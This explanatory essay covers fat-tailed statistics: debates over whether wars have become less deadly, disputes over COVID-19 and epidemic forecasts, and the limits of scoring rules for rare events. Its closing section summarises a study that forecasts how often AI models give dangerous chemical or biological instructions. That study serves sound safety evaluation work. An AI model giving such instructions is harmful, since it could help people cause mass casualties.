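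None of these ratios is precise. When we put the paper's printed estimates into its own formula, the shadow mean for wars with more than 145,000 deaths is about 30 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean. If we hold the scale fixed and vary the tail estimate across its 95% interval, the shadow mean ranges from about 15 million to 54 million, or from slightly below the sample mean to about three times it. A sample mean usually misses part of a fat tail, but we can't establish from these data how much is missing.

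The shadow mean describes how bad wars are on average. To see whether wars have changed, Cirillo and Taleb examined the waiting times between large conflicts.

| Deaths of at least | Average wait, raw deaths | Average wait, rescaled deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24 years | 10 years |
| 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

Cirillo and Taleb point out that sixty years without a conflict of more than 5 million deaths is far too short to show that the risk has fallen. If such conflicts start at random, the probability of a gap at least that long is 52% using the raw average time between them and 18% using the rescaled average. But the averages cover 2,000 years, and any missing ancient conflicts would make them too long. When Cirillo and Taleb restricted the record to the 504 conflicts since 1500, they found no significant difference in the number of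 conflicts across parts of the period.

That test looks for an uneven rate anywhere in five centuries, so it is less likely to detect a single drop in 1945 than a direct comparison of the years before and after would be. Cirillo and Taleb didn't make that comparison, and because their dataset isn't public, nobody else can make it with the same figures. They reasonably conclude that the data are not evidence for or against a structural change. But they go too far when they write that humanity has been "as violent as usual" in the last 500 years, because failing to find a trend does not show that there was none.

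### Change points in fat-tailed data

A change-point method estimates the date at which a distribution changed, if it did. The simplest methods look for a shift in the average, which doesn't work here because one World War can outweigh all the other wars in the period being averaged. Two research groups have developed alternatives, and both find changes.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, model all of the interstate wars instead of only the largest. Slides from the University of Oslo give the kind of distribution they use. In the notation used here, the probability that a war has at most z battle deaths is

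P(Z ≤ z) = [w/(1 + w)]^a, with w = ((z − 1000)/μ)^α.

The parameter μ sets the typical size, and the parameter a shapes the lower end of the curve. For large z, the chance of exceeding z is close to a·((z − 1000)/μ)^(−α), so the distribution has a power-law tail. For each candidate date, the analyst fits one curve to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, then measures how well the pair describes the data. Such a curve allows for huge wars, and each one counts as only one observation among many. Since most wars are fairly small, the result depends mainly on them and provides little information about the most extreme ones.

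The most likely date for the break was 1950, when the Korean War began, but this is uncertain. *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes an earlier analysis by the same group that pointed to 1965. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort told the magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

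More recent slides from the University of Oslo extend the list to 97 wars, up to 2023. The median size of a war did not change significantly, but the upper quartile did (p = 0.022). This fits Clauset's counts, in which 19 of the 56 wars that started before 1940 were large (34%), compared with 5 of the 39 that started later (13%). If the 24 large wars were a random selection from the 95, the chance of five or fewer among the later 39 would be 1.7%, without adjusting for the choice of date. However, the upper quartile is only about 27,000 deaths, roughly 600 times smaller than the death toll of the Second World War.

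Fagan and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the distribution of war sizes. Their method divides the sequence of wars into segments and describes each segment by the share of its wars that fall below various sizes. More of these sizes are in the tail than in the middle, which gives larger wars extra weight. The method then selects the division that best describes the data, after a penalty for each additional change point. Because it uses shares instead of averages, the size of a single war can't dominate the result. However, a detected change could come from any part of the distribution, not just the tail. The method also ignores the time between wars, so it can't detect a change in how often they start.

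Fagan and colleagues first tested the available methods on simulated power-law data whose tail exponent rose once, from 1.05 to 1.55, after 300 values. Most methods failed, and some detected more than 50 changes. The method above worked best, with two different penalties. On simulated data with no change, it correctly detected none in only about 55% of trials with one penalty, and it detected three or more in about 64% with the other. The researchers therefore rely mainly on dates found with both penalties. This helps, but agreement between the penalties is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests, because both use the same data and often lead to false detections.

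They applied the method to two lists that include civil as well as interstate wars. In the raw Correlates of War data, the method found changes in 1913 and 1946 under both penalties. In the second list, which the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch compiled, it found no date under both penalties for raw deaths, but it found 1994 under both after adjustment for population. Across all versions of the data, the changes cluster around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and the early 1990s. Cirillo and Taleb's upper-limit transformation made little difference, because no war on these lists killed a large share of the world's population in battle.

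The dates 1913 and 1946 mark the beginning and end of an exceptionally violent period. They support Pinker and Spagat's claim that wars became less deadly after 1946 than in the decades just before, but they don't show that wars are less deadly now than in the nineteenth century.

### Dividing by world population

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from whether they count deaths or deaths per head. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) shows the difference this makes most clearly, by running the same analysis both ways on 570 interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007.

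For each possible break year and each of several size thresholds, van Weezel took the share of earlier wars that reached the threshold and updated it with the later wars. The probability of a decline is the chance that the updated share is lower than the original. Counting wars above a threshold avoids the problem of fat tails, because a war with 16 million deaths counts once, the same as a war just over the threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, the probability of a decline in raw deaths never exceeded 0.37. When deaths were divided by world population, the probability passed 0.66, which van Weezel treats as "likely", for every break year from 1940 on, and it was highest for 1947.

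Two features of the calculation lower these figures. The updated share combines the old wars with the new ones, so any change looks smaller than it would in a direct comparison. The raw average also includes the minimum size of 1,000 deaths, which every war on the list reaches, so the probability of a decline there is always zero. Excluding that size would raise the peak from 0.37 to about 0.42, still below one half.

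Spagat and colleagues report that an earlier study by Spagat and van Weezel found the same contrast. That study considered only 1945 and 1950 as break dates, and it found evidence of a decline from 1950, but only for deaths per 100,000 people.

The contrast is mostly arithmetic. Let X be the number of deaths in a war and N the world population. If raw war sizes follow an unchanging power law, then

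P(X/N > s) = P(X > s·N) ≈ C·(s·N)^(−α).

With α = 0.53, a tripling of the population cuts by 44% the chance that a war exceeds any given death rate, even though the sizes of wars have not changed. This is a real fall in risk for an average person, but it is not evidence that states have become less willing to fight or better at stopping wars.

Whether to adjust for population therefore depends on what we want to know. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a larger population anywhere means more deaths in every war. Under that assumption, doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Cirillo and Taleb add that a falling death rate is little comfort if the number of deaths stays high. In reply, Spagat and colleagues compare war deaths with homicides, for which both the number and the rate are useful. In 2018, India had more than 12 times as many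 homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's.

Williams, in *Is War Less Deadly?*, contrasts Pinker, who divides by world population, with Braumoeller, who thinks a different reference group is better. According to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's summary, Braumoeller measures the frequency of war by counting wars per pair of states that could realistically fight each other. The restriction to realistic pairs matters because the number of states has grown nearly tenfold in 200 years, so the number of possible pairs has grown nearly a hundredfold. Dividing by all possible pairs would show a steep decline even if the number of wars per year had stayed constant.

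### A more complete list of wars

The Correlates of War list may obscure a decline because it omits some nineteenth-century wars. Spagat and colleagues explain that it includes a war from before 1920 only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite the colonial conquests of the period. Spagat and colleagues also believe it overstates battle deaths in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s by at least a factor of two.

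They instead used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Each war on the list caused at least 500 battlefield deaths, but the two sides did not have to be recognised states. For their test, they counted how many wars above a given size started each year before and after 1950.

When wars of all sizes are counted together, they have clearly become less frequent. At the earlier rate of 1.34 a year, 82 wars would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did (p < 0.0001). The evidence of a decline is weaker for wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths (p ≈ 0.03), and there is no good evidence of one for the largest quarter of wars. However, the test would usually miss a 30% decline among wars above the median, and it is even less likely to detect one that size among larger wars.

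These p-values treat the old rate as exactly known. If we allow for the uncertainty in both periods, the p-value for all wars is still below 0.001, but the one for wars above the median rises to about 0.06. The largest wars on the list, those with more than 100,000 battle deaths, started about once every 15 years in both periods, with ten in the 151 years to 1950 and four in the 61 years after.

Adjusting for population makes the case for a decline much stronger. The new list has almost 1.5 times as many battle deaths a year after 1950 as in the nineteenth century, but less than half as many per head. When Spagat and colleagues measured war sizes per head, they found evidence of a decline even for wars that killed as large a share of the population as several hundred thousand deaths would today.

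Battle deaths are also an incomplete measure of how deadly wars are. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that better military medicine turns deaths into injuries, so battle deaths can fall even if fighting does not. Spagat and colleagues accept this but regard saving lives as part of the decline. They also point to a bias in the other direction, because counts of battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than combat did in every war before the Second World War. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China has roughly 100,000 battle deaths on the new list, but historians put total deaths in the tens of millions.

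Spagat and colleagues also looked for a historical reason for a change in 1950, which the purely statistical studies did not do. They argue that the great powers learned to keep wars limited from the Korean War, in which each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country. This makes the date more plausible, although historians could probably find a turning point near many other dates.

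### Small wars that become large

The evidence for fewer wars is much stronger than the evidence for fewer very large ones. Whether having fewer wars also makes very large ones rarer depends on how wars become large. Clauset, Walter and colleagues examined this in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), using data on fighting within civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. They found that escalation was the main cause, although civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large.

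If most large wars begin as smaller ones that escalate, halving the number of wars should halve the number of large ones, as long as the chance of escalation stays the same. That chance could have fallen after 1945 because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious, or risen because weapons became more destructive. The study's data begin in 1946, so they can't show whether it changed.

Recent counts of conflicts also reveal little about the risk of a war with millions of deaths, because most of the conflicts counted are small. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program and PRIO count conflicts since 1946 with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, while the Correlates of War list requires 1,000. The number of conflicts fell after the Cold War and later rose again. For 2024 they counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, more than in any earlier year of the series, which contradicts any claim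 that armed conflict in general keeps becoming rarer. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is more relevant to the risk of a very large war. Spagat and colleagues judged in 2023 that it was almost certainly already among the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, though they add that one war can't reverse the patterns they found.

### What both sides can accept

The critics do not dispute that fewer people have died in battle since 1945 than in the decades before, and Pinker does not claim that another enormous war is impossible. The stationary model rules out only a dramatic fall in the global risk, and Clauset suggests that war may have become rarer among Western powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

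The counts of large interstate wars are consistent with both views. There were 19 in the 117 years to 1939 and 5 in the following 64, so the later rate is about half the earlier one. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.3, which is consistent with anything from an 86% fall to a 30% rise.

The data provide almost no information about whether the risk of a war as large as the Second World War has changed. Clauset's model implies one such war about every 161 years and a 43% chance of at least one in a century. At that rate, the 81 years since 1945 would pass without one 60% of the time. If the risk had halved in 1945, that figure would be 78%. The absence of such a war therefore multiplies the odds that the risk has halved, rather than stayed the same, by only 1.3.

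## Forecasting from few events, and judging the forecasters

A correct forecast of a fat-tailed quantity can look wrong in most years. Suppose yearly losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and a forecaster who knows this predicts the true mean, 3, every year. In 81% of years the loss is below 3, by 1.4 on average. In the other 19% it is above 3, by 6 on average. The errors cancel in the long run, but the forecaster seems to exaggerate in about four years out of five. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives the example of a lognormal variable that falls below its mean 85% of the time and below 13% of its mean half the time.

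The forecaster could instead predict the median loss, 1.59, which gives the smallest expected absolute error. Over 20 years those forecasts add up to 32, while the expected total loss is 60. An insurer that set premiums this way would expect to collect about half of what it pays out.

A record of past forecasts is also a poor guide to how large the errors will be. In half of all 20-year records, no loss exceeds 9.5, but losses above 9.5 account for 38% of the expected absolute error of the forecaster who predicts 3. The average error in a typical record is therefore too low, for the same reason that the sample mean is.

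### The dispute over COVID-19 forecasts

In 2020 the *International Journal of Forecasting* accepted papers from both sides of a dispute over pandemic forecasts. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, argued that the forecasts had been badly wrong and had led governments into harmful decisions. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied that forecasting a single number was a mistake, whether or not the number proved correct.

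Ioannidis and colleagues listed predictions beside outcomes, including these:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York State, spring 2020 | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
| Deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths by the end of June 2020 if states reopened | 350,000 | about 123,000 |
| UK deaths from swine flu, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |

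A list of failures can't show how often forecasts fail, and even good forecasts of a skewed quantity would usually be too high. The swine flu forecast is stronger evidence than the others, because it gave a range and the outcome fell well below it.

Later evaluations covered far more forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that around two thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. These results support the complaint about accuracy without relying on the worst examples.

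The COVID-19 death toll shows the danger of judging too early. In June 2020, Ioannidis and colleagues contrasted about 410,000 deaths with the more than 50 million from the Spanish flu, though they acknowledged that millions might still die. According to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, the World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

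Taleb and colleagues based their case partly on slow convergence. They treat any variable with α ≤ 2.5 as unforecastable in practice, a rule that Cirillo repeats in a section of the review *Forecasting* (2020). This is too strict as a rule about averages, because at α = 2.5 about 75 Pareto observations estimate an average as well as 30 Gaussian ones. The rule also concerns the sizes of many separate epidemics, whereas a forecast of next week's hospital patients starts from this week's number, so its error need not have the same tail.

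Their argument about growth rates applies more directly. If infections double every three days, they multiply by 1,024 in 30 days. If growth is 20% slower, they multiply by 256, so the forecast is four times too high. Over one week, the same mistake makes it only 1.4 times too high. More generally, let X = e^(rt) be the size after t days at growth rate r. If r is exponentially distributed with rate λ, then

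P(X > x) = P(r > (log x)/t) = x^(−λ/t).

The uncertainty about r is thin-tailed, but X has a tail exponent of λ/t, which halves when the forecast horizon doubles. This result depends on the distribution assumed for r, since a Gaussian r makes X lognormal. Ioannidis and colleagues make the same practical point when they list sensitivity to small errors, which they regard as impossible to fix, among the causes of forecasting failure.

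Taleb and colleagues also argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its outcome if people changed their behaviour because of it. They are right about forecasts of what would happen without any response. The argument is weaker for the Georgia forecast, which assumed reopening, although people may have stayed cautious on their own. It hardly applies to predictions of the next day's deaths, which Ioannidis and colleagues say also failed. If forecasters state which policy they assume, others can at least check the forecast when that policy is followed.

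The two sides differ most over precaution. Taleb and colleagues compare early action to buying fire insurance before there is evidence of a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long lockdown may cost more than the house. They want forecasters to consider extreme harms from lockdowns as well as from the disease. A fat tail in epidemic deaths is a reason to spend money on prevention, but it doesn't determine how much a particular measure is worth. Both groups favour cheap measures such as masks, and Taleb and colleagues describe lockdowns as the result of failing to act earlier.

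The two papers differ less on point forecasts than their titles suggest. Ioannidis and colleagues write that serious modellers use the full range of predicted outcomes and never summarise a skewed distribution by a point estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), concluded that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard".

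### How fat is the tail of epidemic deaths?

The claim that epidemics are fat-tailed comes from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They collected 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 with at least 1,000 deaths, and fitted a tail to the 25 with about 200,000 deaths or more. They estimated 1/α as 1.62, so α is about 0.62, and the mean would be infinite if there were no limit on deaths.

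The standard error of 1/α is 0.52, so the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 and includes values with a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb checked their result by changing every death toll at random by up to 20%, and the estimate of 1/α stayed above 1 in all 10,000 trials. But this tests only the effect of errors in the recorded tolls. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the trials, about a fifth of the standard error that comes from having only 25 large epidemics.

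They also calculated a shadow mean, with the world population as the upper limit on deaths. For epidemics above the threshold, they reported a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million, but their printed estimates imply about 57 million. They used a scale that already allows for the 35% of epidemics above the threshold, so 20 million is roughly the mean for all 72 epidemics. They then multiplied by 35% again to get an overall mean of 7 million. Correcting this makes the gap between the shadow mean and the sample mean much larger, but no more certain. Across the 95% interval for α, with the fitted scale held fixed, the shadow mean above the threshold ranges from about 3 million to 275 million.

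Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are only the most noticed ones. The earliest one listed from sub-Saharan Africa dates from 1920. Taleb and colleagues reply that extreme value theory is meant for studying extremes, and that α stays stable in random subsets of 30 epidemics. They are right about missing *small* outbreaks. Adding those to the list would lower the chance that a given outbreak becomes a catastrophe, but would change neither α nor the number of catastrophes per century.

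Large epidemics missing from the record can bias the estimated tail exponent. Suppose the chance that an epidemic is recorded is proportional to x^β, where x is its death toll. If the true tail exponent is α, the recorded epidemics have an exponent of α − β. If every tenfold increase in deaths doubles the chance of being recorded, β is 0.30, and a recorded exponent of 0.62 corresponds to a true one of 0.92. Random subsets of the list can't reveal this bias, because they have the same gaps.

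Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, found evidence of such gaps. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths each. Corral also showed that a lognormal distribution, cut off below 1,000 deaths, fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest, but the lognormal was significantly better when the fit included more epidemics. Samples simulated from the lognormal produced the same graphs that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence for a power law.

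Corral also has doubts because the estimated α rises with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce such a rise. However, when we repeat the calculation from the published list, the estimate exceeds 1 only with the five largest epidemics or fewer, and its standard error is then at least 45% of the estimate. The data don't rule out a power law either, and Corral notes that one is plausible in theory because a simple model of contagion gives α = 1/2 when control measures keep the average number of new infections per case near one.

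The lognormal is not much more reassuring. Its σ is 3.6, so an average needs roughly 650 epidemics to stabilize, by the threshold of e^(σ²/2). Under Corral's fit, an epidemic that has already killed a million people has an expected final toll of more than 100 million, but the 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It leaves out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed the course of many of them. It estimates a tail exponent of 0.71 for intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of world population. Cirillo and Taleb's α describes total deaths, so the two exponents measure different things. A long epidemic can have a huge toll and a low intensity.

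Marani and colleagues assumed that the distribution of intensity stays constant while the number of epidemics per year changes. They estimate that, at the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, one as intense as the Spanish flu would occur about once every 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. This interval reflects only errors in the historical records, as do the trials in Cirillo and Taleb's paper. The fit uses 151 epidemics above its threshold, and the usual large-sample formula for such a fit gives an interval of roughly 150 to 1,100 years.

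They also give a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, but that figure assumes a pandemic eight times as intense as the recorded one, to allow for deaths that control measures may have prevented. For a pandemic of the recorded intensity, which they expect once in 59 years, the same calculation gives 82%.

### Whether it happens and how large it is

Much of the research on forecasting uses yes-or-no questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run tournaments in which participants answer such questions about world events by giving probabilities. Tetlock and Taleb wrote a paper in 2013 on the difference between these questions and real exposures, where the size of the event matters. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) develops the mathematics.

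For a Pareto tail with α > 1, the average of the losses above a high level K is K·α/(α − 1). For a Gaussian, this average approaches K as K rises. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people next year. One believes α = 3 and so expects 1.5 million deaths if such an epidemic happens, while the other believes α = 1.2 and expects 6 million. They will always get the same score on the yes-or-no question, although one expects four times as many deaths as the other.

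The probability of an event and its expected loss can move in opposite directions. If a lognormal variable keeps the same mean while its σ rises from 1 to 3, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 7%, but the share of the mean that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 93%. Taleb argues that psychologists who accuse people of overestimating rare dangers have often confused the two quantities, since a person who worries about a 1% risk may be thinking of the size of the loss.

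Taleb concludes that yes-or-no forecasts are of little use for managing risk, because matching a loss with no upper limit would take infinitely many of them. When losses have a limit, a small number of forecasts can give a rough estimate of the expected loss. Suppose forecasters give the chance of more than 1 million deaths, more than 2 million, more than 4 million and so on. Thirteen such questions are enough to reach the world population, and the answers determine the expected deaths from events above a million to within a factor of two. However, if α = 1, the thirteen ranges defined by these questions contribute about equally to the expected deaths, and a tournament can test forecasts only for the lowest few.

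### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Tournaments usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A proper score doesn't ensure that the most accurate forecaster will probably win.

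Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 1%, and another says 0.1%.

| | Says 1% | Says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score in a year without the event | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score in a year with the event | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |

The forecaster who says 0.1% scores slightly better in every quiet year. If the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in 20 years is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the forecaster who understates the risk tenfold wins 82% of the time. One catastrophe would reverse the ranking. A forecaster who is rewarded for being ahead after 20 years has a reason to understate the risk.

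The comparison needs about 1,300 years, or 1,300 independent questions of the same kind, for the correct forecaster to be ahead 95% of the time. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reduces this to about 800. It penalizes the understatement more heavily when the catastrophe happens, but the 20-year result is still 82%. A tournament needs far fewer questions when the probabilities are moderate. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% will rank above one who says 40% with the same 95% reliability after about 230 questions.

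Taleb points out that the Brier score is thin-tailed whatever quantity the question is about, because the score always lies between 0 and 1. Its average therefore converges at the ordinary rate. In this example even that rate is too slow to tell the two forecasters apart, because the expected difference between their scores is only 0.00008 a year.

### Why average scores cannot identify a tail

No score can reward forecasters for getting the tail exponent α right, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Such a score would need to have its lowest expected value when the forecast is the true α. Squared error meets this requirement for the mean, and absolute error meets it for the median.

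Suppose such a score existed. The forecast "3" must then have a better expected score than "1.5" when losses come from a population with α = 3, and a worse one when they come from a population with α = 1.5. As we mix the two populations and raise the share of the second, the difference between the expected scores changes linearly and switches sign, so at some mixture the two scores are equal. But any mixture that contains some of the second population has α = 1.5, because the fatter tail dominates far out. The forecast "1.5" should therefore have the better expected score at that mixture, which is a contradiction.

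Asking forecasters for a whole distribution doesn't remove the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under any proper score, forecasts with arbitrarily large differences in the tail can have nearly the same expected score. One common proper score is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for exceeding every possible level. Suppose 999 in 1,000 losses come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the other comes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1. A forecaster who leaves out the Pareto part has an expected score less than one part in a million worse than a perfect forecaster's. Yet the true chance of a loss above 100 is one in a million, while the incomplete forecast puts it below one in 10^43.

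The theorem means that a good average score is not evidence that a forecast's tail is accurate. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates machine-learning forecasts with proper scores, acknowledges this limitation and adds that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. The theorem does not rule out estimating α from data or scoring the probability of exceeding a fixed level.

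Another approach is to test calibration in the tail separately, as Allen and colleagues propose in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024). This keeps ordinary outcomes from hiding an error in the tail. In a simple version, the analyst first counts how many outcomes exceed a high level. If 1,000 forecasts each gave a 1% chance of exceeding it, about ten outcomes should. The analyst then compares the sizes of those outcomes with the predicted tail. If the forecasts imply α = 3 and the truth is 1.5, half of these outcomes will fall where the forecasts put only the largest quarter. Detecting this reliably takes about 20 such outcomes, or 2,000 forecasts at 1% each.

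### What to report instead of one number

*Spatio-Temporal COVID-19 Modeling*, a review of pandemic models, recommends probabilities and scenarios over long-range single numbers. For a fat-tailed risk, the probabilities should cover several sizes of loss and several plausible tails. Suppose a 100-year record has ten losses above $1 billion, with an estimated α of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5. A forecast for the next ten years could then look like this:

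| α | Loss above $1 billion | Above $10 billion | Above $100 billion | Expected total from losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | infinite without a limit |
| 1.5 | 63% | 3.1% | 0.1% | $3 billion |
| 2 | 63% | 1.0% | 0.01% | $2 billion |

All three tails give the same probability in the first column, but their probabilities in the third differ by a factor of a hundred. As with the shadow mean, errors in α don't cancel out. If the three tails are equally plausible, the chance of a loss above $100 billion is 0.37%, nearly four times the chance under the middle estimate of α.

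In a stress case, planners set probabilities aside and check whether a city or a company would survive a loss of a stated size. Ioannidis and colleagues object that there is no single worst case, and ask whether governments should prepare for events with a chance of 0.1%, 0.001% or something far smaller. Dutch flood defences, which both papers cite, are one answer. In densely populated areas, the Netherlands aims to withstand floods that come once in 10,000 years. Nobody has 10,000 years of measurements, so engineers must extrapolate the height of such a flood from a fitted tail. But with a stated standard, the public knows which risk remains, and the country can compare the cost of a higher standard with the damage it would prevent.

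### A test with language models

Extrapolation from a tail is easier to test when researchers can generate the extreme cases themselves. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely an AI model was to give dangerous chemical or biological instructions in response to each of many requests. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They transformed each probability p into −log(−log p), fitted a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare they were, and extended it. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A lognormal model fitted to all the requests in the sample was too low 72% of the time. Some of the line's misses were very large, and its average error was 1.7 powers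 of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the lognormal. In tests that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues could check these forecasts because they had generated 100,000 requests for each substance and drew the small and large samples from the same source. After a model's release, users may send different kinds of requests, which the fitted line does not account for.
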